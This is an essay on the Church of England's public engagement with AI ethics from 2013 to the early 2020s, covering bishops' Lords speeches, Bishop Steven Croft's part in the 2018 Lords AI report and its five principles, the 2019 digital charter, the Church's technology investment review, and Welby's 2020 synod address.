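# The Church of England and AI ethics under Archbishop Justin Welby, 2013 to 2025

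## How the Church of England forms public positions, and its first statements on AI, to early 2018

Justin Welby was Archbishop of Canterbury, the senior bishop of the Church of England, from 4 February 2013 to 6 January 2025. The Church of England is the country's established church. The monarch is its supreme governor, and 26 of its bishops sit in the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament. While Welby was in office, the Church began to speak publicly about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Bishops raised the subject in the Lords, and one helped write a parliamentary report on it. In 2024 the Church's national assembly, the General Synod, endorsed the Rome Call, a non-binding statement of AI ethics that began at the Vatican.

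Welby's part in this is harder to establish than one might expect from his title, because several bodies share responsibility for forming the Church's public positions and an archbishop does not fully control any of them.

### Who can decide what

The Archbishop of Canterbury oversees the southern two-thirds of England and the Archbishop of York the north. The Church of England describes the two as jointly leading its vision and direction. But each of its 42 dioceses has its own bishop, and the Archbishop of Canterbury cannot impose policy on these bishops, so he works by chairing, convening and persuading. For example, when members of the General Synod asked what the bishops were doing to help families pass on the faith, Welby replied, in the Church of England's *General Synod February 2018 Questions* (2018), that he and the Archbishop of York had circulated a discussion paper to all bishops,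 hoping to start a wide discussion in the dioceses. He may speak in public on any subject, but neither his speeches nor his signature bind the Church in law.

The bishops in the Lords, known as the Lords Spiritual, are just as loosely organised. UK Parliament lists five who sit because of their office (the two archbishops and the bishops of London, Durham and Winchester) and 21 other diocesan bishops who enter by seniority. Suffragan bishops, who assist a diocesan bishop, have no seat. According to *Lords Spiritual*, a guide on the Church of England in Parliament website, the bishops sit as independent members with no leader or chief whip. One of them serves as Convenor, who calls their meetings and deals with the other groups in the House. Each bishop volunteers to cover one or two policy areas, usually because of their interests, expertise or an existing Church post. A bishop who speaks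 on AI has therefore normally chosen the subject, and does not commit the other 25 to a position.

The General Synod, made up of houses of bishops, clergy and laity, makes law for the Church. Its Measures have the force of an Act of Parliament once Parliament and the monarch have approved them, and its canons bind the clergy. An ordinary motion on a social question has neither effect, but it can express Synod's views and urge action. For example, the 2024 motion on work and AI, as the Church of England printed it, would have Synod "affirm", "endorse", "commend", "encourage" and "call for".

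A Synod vote can still matter. In February 2017 Synod unanimously asked for a lower maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the gambling machines found in betting shops, and in 2018 the government announced a cut to £2. Reports then suggested that the cut would be delayed until April 2020. The Church of England's *General Synod July 2018 questions paper* (2018) records a Synod member asking what the Church's staff had done about the delay. The reply was that the Bishop of St Albans and others had immediately written to the press. Synod's vote provided a mandate, but individual bishops and staff had to press the government, and ministers made the decision.

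These staff belonged to Mission and Public Affairs (MPA), the national council and team for social and political questions. MPA briefs bishops and prepares papers for Synod. A separate body, the Faith and Order Commission (FAOC), advises on theology. Neither can commit the Church to a policy. The 2024 motion called on both to advise on what makes work purposeful, dignified and fair.

### Two speeches in the Lords

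Peter Forster, then Bishop of Chester, was among the first bishops to raise AI in Parliament. On 8 February 2017 the Lords debated an amendment by Lord Lucas that would have given Ofcom, the communications regulator, power to evaluate algorithms and publish the results. Church of England in Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill* (2017) reprints the exchange. Forster called the amendment important, mainly because of the larger issue behind it. Citing Moore's law, he argued that computing power had been doubling every two years and that the House should assume it would keep growing. He said AI would also become more prevalent, and more potent in the hands of terrorists. Ofcom could not be expected to deal with all that, he said, and he asked, "Where is this owned in the corridors of government?"

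Baroness Buscombe, replying for the government, said that algorithms were too varied for a single approach and that companies had legitimate reasons to protect how theirs worked. She added that from 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation would let people object to algorithmic decisions that used their personal data and significantly affected them. In her printed reply, she named no minister or department as the owner of the risks. The amendment went no further. The idea of auditing algorithms came from Lucas. Forster's contribution, in a two-paragraph speech, was to ask who owned the risks.

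Paul Butler, the Bishop of Durham, approached AI through concern about jobs. On 26 June 2017, in the debate on the Queen's Speech, which set out the government's programme for the coming session, he described life in the north-east of England as more precarious than elsewhere after decades of structural disadvantage. The government had promised laws to keep Britain ahead in new industries such as electric cars. Butler, whose region has a long history of manufacturing, wanted technical education that led to good jobs and took account of how the next generation of automation would affect people's livelihoods. Church of England in Parliament's *Queen's Speech 2017* (2017) also records him telling the House that the Church had already done "invaluable work" on the economic and ethical implications of automation and AI, and looked forward to working with the government on an industrial strategy.

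He did not identify that work, and others close to the subject gave a less favourable account. A month later, two bishops told the *Church Times*, the Anglican weekly, that the Church must start considering AI now. They were Richard Cheetham, Bishop of Kingston, and Steven Croft, Bishop of Oxford, who had just joined the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Lords AI Committee).

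### Cheetham and the robotics laboratory

Kingston is a suffragan see, so Cheetham could not make his case in the Lords. He recounts in *About me* that he read physics and philosophy at Oxford and taught physics at a Yorkshire comprehensive and then at Eton before ordination. He worked through Equipping Christian Leadership in an Age of Science (ECLAS), a research and training project based at St John's College, Durham.

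David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and theologian, and Tom McLeish, a physicist, had founded the project because they thought church leaders were afraid of science. In March 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave it more than £700,000 for three years, with Cheetham as the third leader, according to Church Times' *C of E backs scheme to promote relationship between science and faith* (2015). The money paid for a survey of church leaders, teaching materials for more than a thousand trainee clergy and grants of up to £10,000 for local churches. The project covered science in general, and AI was one conference topic alongside cosmology, evolution and neuroscience.

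In one strand, bishops and other leaders visited Durham University's laboratories to meet researchers. Eurobishop's *Epiphany and the Search for Extra Terrestrial Intelligence* (2017), a participant's blog post, describes a session in early January 2017, a month before Forster's speech. The group heard a lecture on AI and robotics from Andrew Graystone and visited the university's robotics laboratory. They discussed whether machines have rights, whether torturing a robot would be permissible, sex with robots, and the threat to jobs, especially those of the poor. Speakers warned them that there was very little theological engagement with any of these subjects, which fits poorly with Butler's phrase "invaluable work".

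That July, in Church Times' *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (2017), Cheetham said that AI was a powerful tool with potential for good or ill, and that the question was how to use it well. His more searching point was about what a human being is. People had once put animals, humans and machines in "completely different boxes", he said, but science was now showing how much humans share with animals and, increasingly, with machines. He asked how this affected the belief that humans are made in the image of God.

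The belief that humans are made in the image of God comes from the first chapter of Genesis, and many Christians base human dignity on it. Theologians have long disagreed about what the image consists of. Those who locate it in the power of reason face a difficulty if machines come to reason. Locating it in relationships with God and other people avoids that difficulty, but raises the question of what happens to a relationship when one side is a machine.

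Cheetham's example concerns the second of these. Robots were starting to replace human carers in places such as Japan, and his project had begun to examine how this would affect the way society viewed old people and people with dementia. His main worry, then, was that handing over their care could change how others regarded them, even if the robots did the job well. He offered no answer in the interview, and said only that the Church did not want to be "playing catch-up".

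The project's research suggests why so few of his colleagues joined in. Lydia Reid, its researcher, asked senior church leaders whether they would discuss science-based issues in public. *Building Enthusiasm and Overcoming Fear* (Reid and Wilkinson, 2021) reports that most of those without a scientific background declined, asked for more detail about the issues, or passed the task to a known expert. They did not want to look uninformed or be drawn into a staged fight between science and religion. The 20 interviewees were unusually well disposed to science (a quarter had a scientific background), so church leaders in general were probably more reluctant. Because bishops choose their own subjects, a habit of deferring to the known expert would leave AI to one or two people.

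After its first grant, ECLAS won a further year's funding to study AI, technology and the training of clergy, and in 2023 a five-year grant of £6.2 million (University of York, 2023). With MPA, it also organised a meeting on AI and ethics at Lambeth Palace, the archbishop's London residence. Participants discussed automation and work, racial bias and regulation. Welby attended, and Wilkinson steered a telepresence robot around the room from his office in Durham. *Androids, AI, and Archbishops*, from St John's College, Durham, dates the meeting to Wednesday 3 November, so the year was 2021.

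### What the Church's policy staff were doing

ECLAS was linked to MPA from the project's main phase. Reid and Wilkinson say the project's activities included a presence inside the MPA division to give expert advice on complex issues, and MPA staff helped Reid reach bishops for interviews. Butler may have had this work in mind, though nothing he said confirms it.

MPA's director, Malcolm Brown, was an ethicist whose first research was on market economics. In March 2018 he recorded a conversation about AI with the artist in residence at CenSAMM, a centre for the study of apocalyptic and millenarian movements. The summary in CenSAMM's *Leila's Blog 12* (2018) says they discussed what religious communities can contribute to current debates on AI ethics, but it gives none of Brown's arguments. It is evidence only that the Church's chief policy official was engaging with the subject by then. By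 2021 he had set up a hub for AI, robotics and big data in his department.

The Lords AI Committee gave the Church an obvious opportunity to make a formal statement when it called for evidence in July 2017. It received 223 written submissions, according to Croft on Church of England in Parliament. No submission from MPA has come to light, though it may have sent one. Synod was not pressing its staff on AI either. Members submitted 93 questions for the February 2018 session, ten of them for the MPA Council, on subjects that included rural bank closures, plastic, dementia and betting terminals. The index lists none on AI.

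### Welby, automation and the education debate

Welby came closest to AI policy in these years through work outside the Church. He sat on the Commission on Economic Justice, which the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, had set up to propose reforms to the British economy. According to IPPR's announcement, his fellow commissioners included Frances O'Grady, head of the Trades Union Congress, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of applied AI at the AI company DeepMind.

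On 28 December 2017 the IPPR researchers Mathew Lawrence and Carys Roberts published *Managing automation*, a discussion paper for the commission. They expected automation to change most jobs and abolish relatively few, but saw a danger of inequality as income moved from wages to the owners of machines. To estimate the scale of that danger, they multiplied each occupation's number of jobs by its average pay and its estimated probability of computerisation, then added up the results. The total was £290 billion a year, a third of all wages.

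That figure is an upper limit. The probabilities came from a 2013 study of American jobs, and according to the notes to IPPR's press release *Greater inequality not mass job losses most likely outcome of automation* (2017), the sum actually shifting from wages to capital would be smaller. The regional figures supported Butler's concern, as 48 per cent of jobs in the north-east had high technical potential for automation, compared with 39 per cent in London.

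Lawrence and Roberts wanted Britain to automate faster, because low investment was holding back productivity and pay. They wanted to spread the gains through wider ownership of capital, and they proposed an Authority for the Ethical Use of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the body that regulates fertility treatment and embryo research. Without such an authority, they argued, unaccountable technology companies would set the ethical norms. The proposal was one possible answer to Forster's question about who owned the risks, although the authority's powers would be mostly advisory. It would "make recommendations to Government and business".

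None of this can simply be credited to Welby. The commission's interim report, IPPR's *Time for Change* (2017), said that members agreed with its broad thrust but not necessarily every word, and that they served as individuals, not as representatives of their organisations. The automation paper was the researchers' own text. Welby is more clearly linked to the final report of September 2018, since Church Times' *Welby backs call for 'purposeful and active state'* (2018) names him as one of its authors. According to The Independent's *UK economy requires fundamental structural shift, says landmark think tank report*, the final report called for "managed automation", with heavy spending on retraining displaced workers.

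By custom the archbishop leads a debate in the House of Lords each December, and on 8 December 2017 Welby's subject was the role of education in "building a flourishing and skilled society". In his opening speech, reprinted in Church of England in Parliament's *Archbishop leads Lords debate on the role of education in building* (2017), he put AI first in a list of ten emerging technologies that he credited to the World Economic Forum, ahead of robotics, 3D printing and quantum computing. He compared the moment with 1811, when the Luddite protests against machinery began and Anglicans founded the society that built the first national network of church schools. He said that preparing schools, colleges and the welfare system for the new "seismic shift" was among the greatest challenges facing this generation and the next.

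He went on to propose educational remedies: more respect for technical training, lifelong learning, and schools with a clear moral story to tell. He made no proposal about AI itself. The press took up his attack on academic selection, and Church Times' *'Selective education will fail'* (2017) opened with grammar schools.

Croft introduced the subject of AI to the debate. He told the House that he spoke as the bishop of a diocese with more than 280 church schools, as a member of the Lords AI Committee, and as the grandfather of three small boys who would probably never drive a car. He argued in Church of England in Parliament's *Education debate* (2017) that schools should teach the ethics of digital technology as well as the skills.

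## The Bishop of Oxford and the House of Lords report on AI, 2017 to 2018

By the time Croft spoke in the education debate, the Lords AI Committee had nearly finished hearing witnesses. In a November 2018 address to his diocesan synod, published by the Diocese of Oxford, he said that he was invited to join the committee in early 2017, but not who invited him. The House appointed the committee on 29 June 2017. According to Parliament's website, quoted in Premier Christian News' *Bishop joins artificial intelligence committee*, it did so because the subject was topical, could be covered within one session, and did not fit neatly within the remit of any existing committee.

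Croft's own reason, he told the Church Times that July, was that he wanted "a voice of the Church" in a debate about what it means to be human. No source shows Welby taking part in the inquiry, the drafting of the report or the Lords debate that followed. He was not a member of the committee, and Croft's accounts of the work do not mention him.

The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones chaired the 13-member House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was asked to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its *Call for evidence* (2017) contained eleven questions, ranging from whether the excitement about AI was warranted to when a "black box", a system whose reasoning is hidden, might be acceptable. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Its final report, *AI in the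 UK* (2018), also describes visits to DeepMind, the BBC and Cambridge, and a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of learning software behind most of the recent progress in AI.

### Croft's concerns before the report

Croft began his August 2017 blog post, *Artificial Intelligence*, with household examples, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the living room with its cameras and sends the map to its maker. The maker can sell the data to retailers, who then email the owner about cushion covers to match the room. He then turned to driverless lorries, political advertising, autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

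By January 2018 he had a list of eight issues, which he set out for *Church Times* readers in *Tough questions for technology* (2018). They were public debate, truth in politics, work, education, data, ethics, the growth of Britain's AI economy, and leadership. He cited estimates that between 20 and 40 per cent of jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s, and expected the worst effects in poor communities still adjusting to the loss of mining and manufacturing. He thought the large companies would extend their lead unless others had fair access to data. He also complained that leadership was "dispersed and unclear". Forster had told the Lords something similar a year earlier.

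A secular member of the committee could have written most of that list. The theology was in a second list, of questions for the Church, which began with what it means to be human and to be a created being who also creates. In that list Croft was also more radical on economics than the committee would be. He wanted a better vision than free-market capitalism and suggested that society might need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The committee wrote that it was not yet convinced such schemes were the answer.

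On 27 February 2018 he presented his concerns as a set of rules, which he called the "Ten Commandments of AI", at a Westminster eForum seminar on AI policy, according to a trade press report reproduced in Currier (2018), *Top priest shares 'The Ten Commandments of A.I.' for ethical computing*. The committee sent its report to the printers on 13 March.

### What the committee recommended

The report came out on 16 April 2018 with 74 recommendations. Committee members thought Britain was well placed to develop AI, but not to outspend the United States or China, and they called vague talk of "leading" in AI unhelpful. They thought the real risks were more mundane than superintelligent machines. They wanted the competition authority to review the large technology companies' control of data, public money for tools that test datasets for bias, and lifelong retraining. They asked the Law Commission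 to establish who is liable when an AI system causes harm. They said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of neural networks.

The committee opposed a general AI law. "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate," it wrote, and existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. Several witnesses had argued for this. Professor Chris Reed thought no single set of rules could cover every kind of AI, and Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out that companies could escape an AI law by no longer calling their products AI. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted an independent supervisory body, and the Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action against biased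 algorithms. The committee remarked that few witnesses had made clear what specific regulation it should consider.

The committee proposed a voluntary "AI code" for companies and public bodies instead of a law. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body that the government had announced the previous November, would write the code. The committee suggested that the CDEI might also monitor signatories and withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases. The members knew the weakness of voluntary codes. When they asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how it ensured staff followed its ethical principles, he admitted that he struggled to answer. The committee therefore left open the possibility of later basing legislation on the code.

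The Lords committee offered five principles as a starting point. Croft gave his reasons for each on publication day, in *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2018).

1. AI should serve "the common good and benefit of humanity". Croft thought the technology too important to leave to multinational companies acting for their shareholders, or to a tiny group of innovators. He wanted the best minds to work on the planet's most critical problems, and said it would be a tragedy if the main results were better computer graphics and quicker takeaway pizza.
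2. AI should operate on "principles of intelligibility and fairness". He worried about machines that pass for people. A customer might not know whether a call from the bank came from a human being, a job applicant might lose out to a faulty dataset without ever learning of it, and chatbots that sell therapy might exploit vulnerable people.
3. AI should not diminish the data rights or privacy of "individuals, families or communities". Data, he wrote, contains the essence of a person's identity. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook users' data in political campaigns, broke the week after the committee agreed its report.
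4. Citizens have a right to education that lets them "flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI. He expected fewer new jobs than lost ones, and believed that only education, which he considered the government's responsibility, could counter the disruption.
5. AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings. Autonomous weapons would change warfare for ever, he wrote, and Britain defined them differently from other countries. He included deception because of cyberwarfare and covert attempts to sway public opinion.

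### Ten commandments and five principles

Christian Today printed Croft's ten rules in full, so it is possible to compare them with the committee's five.

| Croft's commandment, February 2018 | In the committee's report, April 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. Design AI for all, to benefit humanity | Principle 1, with "the common good" in place of "for all" |
| 2. Transparency and fairness, with AI "well signposted" | Principle 2, with "intelligibility" in place of "transparency"; signposting moves to a recommendation that industry tell consumers when AI makes significant decisions |
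| 3. Do not transgress the data rights and privacy of individuals, families or communities | Principle 3, with "diminish" in place of "transgress" |
| 4. Use AI to reduce inequality of wealth, health and opportunity | No principle; separate recommendations on inequality |
| 5. No criminal use, and no subverting of democracy, truth or courtesy in public discourse | No principle of its own; "deceive" in principle 5 covers part of it |
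| 6. Enhance human labour and creativity rather than replace them | No principle |
| 7. A right to adequate education, so as to flourish in a digital world | Principle 4, without "adequately" or "digital" |
| 8. Never develop or deploy AI without considering the ethical consequences | No principle; the code should ask organisations to consider ethics boards |
| 9. No autonomous power to hurt or destroy | Principle 5, with "deceive" added |
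| 10. Governments should direct the best research to the most urgent problems | No principle; Croft returns to it in his comment on principle 1 |

Five of the ten rules became principles, in their original order and with much of their wording. Those left out included the rules on inequality, replacing human labour and the direction of research, the three that dealt most directly with who gains from AI. The committee may have left out the rule on labour because it expected many jobs to disappear and could not easily set a standard that its own forecast contradicted. The rule is unlikely to have been simply too demanding for business, because IBM and the software company Sage had already adopted similar ones.

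The overlap is also the best evidence of who wrote the five principles. In June 2026 Clement-Jones told the Lords, in a speech reprinted in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI*, that Croft "proposed the ethical framework of five principles" the committee adopted. But he was speaking eight years later and complimenting a colleague. Croft was more modest in 2018, writing that the committee "shaped" the principles towards the end of its inquiry, after listening carefully to people from industry, universities and regulators.

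The two accounts are compatible if Croft supplied a draft and the others cut and reworded it. The phrases about flourishing "mentally, emotionally and economically" and about autonomous power to hurt or destroy were in his speech before the committee had agreed its report. That does not prove he wrote them, since members were drafting in February and he might have been reading out wording others had helped to write. But the chairman, who was in a position to know, credited Croft. Croft was therefore probably the main author of the principles, while the committee chose which of his rules to keep and gave them their authority.

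Clement-Jones added that the five principles had since found their way "in substance" into the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and of the G20 group of large economies. The resemblance is partial. Like the committee's principles, the OECD's, adopted in May 2019, call for AI that benefits people, for fairness, privacy and transparency, and for governments to prepare workers for change. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's a month later. Both sets of principles include safety, but neither bans giving AI autonomous power to hurt or deceive, as the committee's do.

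Most of the ideas that the Lords committee shared with the OECD were in circulation before the committee reported, so the overlap does not show that the OECD borrowed them. The committee's own survey of earlier codes includes IBM's principles of January 2017, which covered transparency and training, and a 2016 British government framework that called for openness, a clear public benefit and minimal intrusion from public bodies. Clement-Jones offered no drafting paper that cited the committee and no official who remembered using its work, either of which would be evidence of borrowing. He had said in 2018 that some members were still discussing AI "in far-flung corners of the world", so the ideas could have reached the OECD that way, but there is no proof that they did.

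### Europe and "Christian values"

In the same publication-day article, Croft gave his own view that the new ethical framework for AI would most likely come from Europe, and above all from the United Kingdom, because of Europe's "strong foundation in Christian values and the rights of the individual". He wrote that it would not come from Silicon Valley, which wanted as little regulation as possible, or from China, which took a very different view of personal data. Church Times' *Artificial Intelligence needs ethics, says Bishop Croft* (2018) reported the remark prominently.

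The committee had also ruled out the United States and China. In arguing for Britain, it cited university research in computing and the humanities, law firms, financial technology, the BBC and a long history of diplomacy, but did not mention religion.

Croft offered no evidence for the religious part of his argument. The United States also has a Christian heritage, and more churchgoers than Britain, so Christian values cannot explain why Europe would succeed where America would not. Croft himself attributed the difference to attitudes to regulation and personal data. His forecast about Europe was fairly accurate, since the European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024, after Britain had left, but the passing of a law does not show that Christianity was the cause. The five principles also do not seem to need a Christian foundation, since Clement-Jones praised them while describing himself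 as a liberal humanist.

Croft put the point differently when he addressed his diocesan synod on 16 November 2018. He said there was room for the UK to offer a vision shaped by "our national values and shared story". He no longer mentioned Europe or named Christian values as the source, although he was speaking to a church audience and ended the address with Christian teaching on what a human being is.

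### The government's reply and the Lords debate

Ministers replied on 28 June 2018 in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), agreeing that a blanket AI law would be wrong. They were less accommodating where the committee asked for something that would bind them. The committee wanted the government to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, which covered only systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and so left out much that other countries counted. The Ministry of Defence had no plans to change it. On intelligibility, ministers warned that too much emphasis on transparency might deter developers, and that transparency was prohibitively difficult for some systems. The committee also asked for schools to teach more about the social and ethical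 side of computing. Ministers answered that the curriculum already covered it and would not change again in that parliament.

The government neither accepted nor rejected the committee's five principles. It said that various "high level themes" were emerging, some of them in the committee's report, and that many were not new. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) would choose its own projects after a consultation. The committee had also asked for a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019, but the government's reply to that recommendation did not mention one.

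When the Lords debated the report on 19 November, Croft called for vigorous public debate about AI. In his speech, published in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate* (2018), he said that conscious machines and killer robots had at first kept him awake at night. He now thought these were probably more than a generation away, and had come to worry about present uses of AI instead. His picture of AI had changed from the Terminator to the supermarket loyalty card, quietly collecting data. He also described the Dearne Valley in his former diocese of Sheffield, where warehouses and call centres had replaced the coalfield's industries and now faced automation themselves.

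He said it would be good to see the government affirm the five principles that afternoon. He also wanted a vigorous public debate about how AI affects our idea of what a human being is, with a stronger voice for civil society. Finally, he asked the minister whether the government's motto was still "move fast and mend things", a play on the technology industry's "move fast and break things".

Hansard (2018), the official record of debates, shows that the minister, Lord Henley, named Croft among four peers who had raised the ethics of AI. But he did not affirm the principles or address the question about the motto. He said the CDEI would look for gaps in regulation and publish its strategy the following spring. He also warned against regulating badly, citing the law that had required a man with a red flag to walk in front of early motor cars. Lord Stevenson, for the Labour opposition, thought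 the government had missed the code's purpose, which was to tell companies clearly what the country expected of them. He said ministers broadly accepted the report's principles but could point to very few actions that put them into practice. Henley gave the government's response five or six out of ten, "or perhaps a little more".

In the month of the debate, the government appointed Croft to the board of the CDEI, the body to which it had referred the proposed code, giving him a chance to press his case from inside. Two years later, a Lords follow-up inquiry was still asking for better coordination of AI policy, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020).

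## The digital charter, the data ethics board and Welby's 2020 address, 2019 to 2022

On 1 July 2019, eight months after Croft joined the CDEI board, Welby went to Facebook's London headquarters to launch a digital charter and the Church's first social media guidelines. He answered questions on a livestream and gave an interview to Nicola Mendelsohn, the company's vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. As Church Times' *C of E* (2019) reported, he told her that there was "no such thing as an alternative fact" and that the comments below an article very quickly turned to "poison". He also said that social media could be only part of a community, because nobody can use it to hold a sick person's hand.

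### A pledge about behaviour

The guidelines apply to anyone who comments on the national social media accounts of the Church and its two archbishops. The nine rules include being honest about who you are, crediting other people's work and "disagreeing well". The Church of England warns that if someone breaks them, its staff may delete the comment, block the user or report the matter to the platform. The charter carries no such sanctions. It is a voluntary pledge for individuals and churches, and at its launch the Church hoped that people of other faiths and of none would use it too (Church of England, 2019).

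People who sign the digital charter accept five values. Truth means checking that a post is fair and factual. Kindness means thinking the best of people, including opponents, and welcome means avoiding church language that outsiders cannot follow. Inspiration means trying to bear witness to one's faith in a way that engages others, and togetherness means treating fellow members of the Church as brothers and sisters. Signatories also agree to pass on any safeguarding concerns and to follow the guidelines.

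The Church of England's digital charter, *A pledge to help make social media and the web more positive*, does not mention AI, ranking algorithms or the duties of technology companies. It comes closest in its opening lines, which express the hope that conversations can "help change someone's newsfeed for the better". A newsfeed depends partly on what people post and partly on the software that selects and orders the posts, but the charter deals only with what people post. If the software favours angry posts, kind ones may reach few readers even if many people sign the charter.

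The charter was therefore about online manners, and only marginally about AI ethics. One of Croft's ten rules of February 2018 had forbidden the use of AI to subvert truth or courtesy in public discourse. The charter was also meant to protect truth and courtesy, but it made users alone responsible for them.

Welby was the charter's public face but probably did not write it. When the General Synod met in York four days after the launch, Sue Booys, who chaired its business committee, congratulated "Adrian Harris and his team", the Church's digital staff. John Sentamu, the Archbishop of York, said that he and Welby had "endorsed" the documents. According to the Church of England's *Report of Proceedings 2019* (2019), Harris had told Booys that 1,450 churches, cathedrals, individuals and institutions had already signed, representing tens of thousands of people. The tens of thousands evidently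 include people whose church or employer had signed for them.

The press covered the launch widely, and Alan Smith, the Bishop of St Albans, obtained a short debate on it in the Lords on 11 July. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2019), he said that 168,000 people had seen the livestream, but that the signatures represented "thousands". Church Times' *Government welcomes C of E social-media guidelines* (2019) reports that the minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, called the charter "commendable". The charter required no action from the government, so he could praise it without making a commitment.

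Stephen Cottrell, then Bishop of Chelmsford and from 2020 Archbishop of York, supported the charter. But he told the House that the internet itself, and especially those who profit from its monopolies, also needed "agreed ethical principles", as the Church of England reported. Smith took a similar view. He and Croft had responded to the government's white paper on online harms, which proposed to regulate the platforms. Smith warned, however, that no regulator would be a "silver bullet".

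### The Church as a shareholder

The Church could also press the companies as an investor, and its staff and advisers dealt with AI more directly in that role. In December 2019 its Ethical Investment Advisory Group (EIAG), which advises the bodies that manage the Church's money, began a review of technology holdings. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the group would consider whether some new technologies undermined "the very idea of God", and that AI was "an important element" of the work, according to Fin24's *Church questions ethics of investment in AI* (2019).

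The review was supposed to take a year, but the report, *Big Tech: Policy and Advice*, came out in September 2022. By then the advisers had settled on the more practical target of companies that collect very large amounts of personal data, use machine learning to predict how people will behave, and sell the predictions, for example to advertisers. The charter had not covered this part of social media.

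The EIAG asked technology companies to commit publicly to transparency that outsiders can verify, human-centred design, the flourishing of children and other vulnerable groups, and an industry that serves the common good. Croft, who wrote the foreword, said that companies were deploying AI much faster than public awareness and good governance could keep up, according to Church Times' *C of E policy commends five benchmarks of moral responsibility* (2022). The investing bodies accepted the advice and promised to assess companies case by case. The Church of England listed AI ethics among the subjects these bodies were already raising with companies.

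It is hard to say how much influence this gave the Church. In December 2020 the Church Commissioners managed £8.7 billion and the Pensions Board £2.8 billion (Church of England, 2020). They were then joining Swedish pension funds and other large investors in a statement on human rights and technology. They needed such allies because their combined £11.5 billion, spread over many kinds of asset, could buy only a small stake in Amazon or Microsoft.

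The archbishop did not direct the Church Commissioners' investments. In 2018 Welby accused Amazon of "paying almost nothing in tax", but the Commissioners defended keeping their shares in the company, saying they could achieve more by being "in the room".

### Welby's lion and elephant

Welby spoke about AI to the General Synod on 10 February 2020, in a presidential address that looked ahead to that summer's Lambeth Conference. The Archbishop of Canterbury calls this meeting roughly every ten years, inviting bishops from across the Anglican Communion, the worldwide group of churches descended from or linked to the Church of England.

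Welby took his main image from the First Epistle of Peter, which compares church leaders to shepherds and the devil to a roaring lion looking for someone to devour. He then told a story he had heard three weeks earlier from Jackson Ole Sapit, the Archbishop of Kenya. When Ole Sapit was 13 or 14, he spent his first night guarding the herds, and his friends told him that a lion roars when it is about to charge. He heard lions roaring all night and was terrified. In the morning his friends admitted that a lion is actually dangerous when it is silent, because then it is stalking.

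Welby said shepherds could make two mistakes. They could "make a lion out of the shadows", treating other people or ideas as enemies, or they could miss the lion that had crept up on them. He named climate change, poverty and modern slavery among the lion's possible faces. He compared biotechnology, information technology, AI and machine learning to animals that the shepherds can hear in the dark but cannot yet identify. "We cannot just assume them to be the face of a lion," he said, according to the official transcript, the Church of England's *Report of Proceedings 2020* (2020).

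Near the start of the address, Welby joked that Synod often talked about elephants in the room, but Peter talked about lions, and said he might come back to elephants later. When he did, he spoke of them as working animals. He said some of the new forms of learning might help the shepherd and be "useful elephants if rightly used", or they might be the lion that makes the world more unjust and unequal. He wanted the Church to engage with science and learn from it without fear.

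The passage is thin as an argument about AI. Welby did not explain how to tell an elephant from a lion, what right use would be, or who should enforce it. His one worked example came from biotechnology. He asked what it would imply about the humanity of disabled people if we could reshape human beings so that nobody had a disability. He mentioned AI and machine learning only in a list. The passage takes up two paragraphs of an address that lasted less than half an hour, in which he spent longer on the welfare of the clergy.

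Welby could have drawn a further point about AI from Ole Sapit's story, but he did not. If the silent lion is the dangerous one, the Church should worry less about the AI that makes headlines than about systems nobody notices. Croft had told the Lords much the same in November 2018.

The press gave the passage more emphasis than he had. Barrhead News opened its report with a warning from the archbishop about AI and "genetics" (he had called it biotechnology), and also mentioned a new official report that found "notable deficiencies" in the rules on AI in the public sector.

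### Croft, Simon Cross and the gig economy

Simon Cross, Croft's research, engagement and parliamentary assistant, also wrote about AI under his own name. His essay for a school of theology, *Why should Christians care about Artificial Intelligence?*, set out three popular views of the technology: that it will always be inferior to people, that it will overtake them, and that it will merge with them. Cross was more worried about a fourth possibility, that a powerful minority will use AI to manipulate everyone else.

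Cross also argued that words such as "learning" and "deciding" apply to computers only by analogy. He drew on Thomas Aquinas, who taught that "love" applies to God in this way, since God's love is like human love in some respects and unlike it in others. Developers who forget this, in Cross's view, credit their machines with too much, and companies have a commercial reason to encourage the mistake. He considered AI a new set of tools, comparable to electricity, and thought general AI was highly speculative and too far off to foresee.

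His other subject was work. In August 2020, *Gig-economy workers are not computers* (Cross, 2020) compared the three largest American carmakers of 1990 with the three largest Silicon Valley companies of 2014. The carmakers were worth $36 billion and employed 1.2 million people, while the Silicon Valley companies were worth more than $1 trillion and employed 137,000. Many of the new jobs were in the gig economy, where workers get tasks one at a time through an app and usually lack the protections of an employee. Cross wanted bishops to scrutinise legislation in Parliament and church members to tip their Uber drivers.

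Croft took up the theme on 14 November 2020 in an address to his diocesan synod. He began with Proposition 22, a measure Californian voters had just approved to let companies such as Uber keep classifying their drivers as contractors. He said that more and more people were in effect "working for algorithms". He distinguished jobs that technology creates, such as software engineering, from those it assists, such as radiography, and those it abolishes, such as operating a lift.

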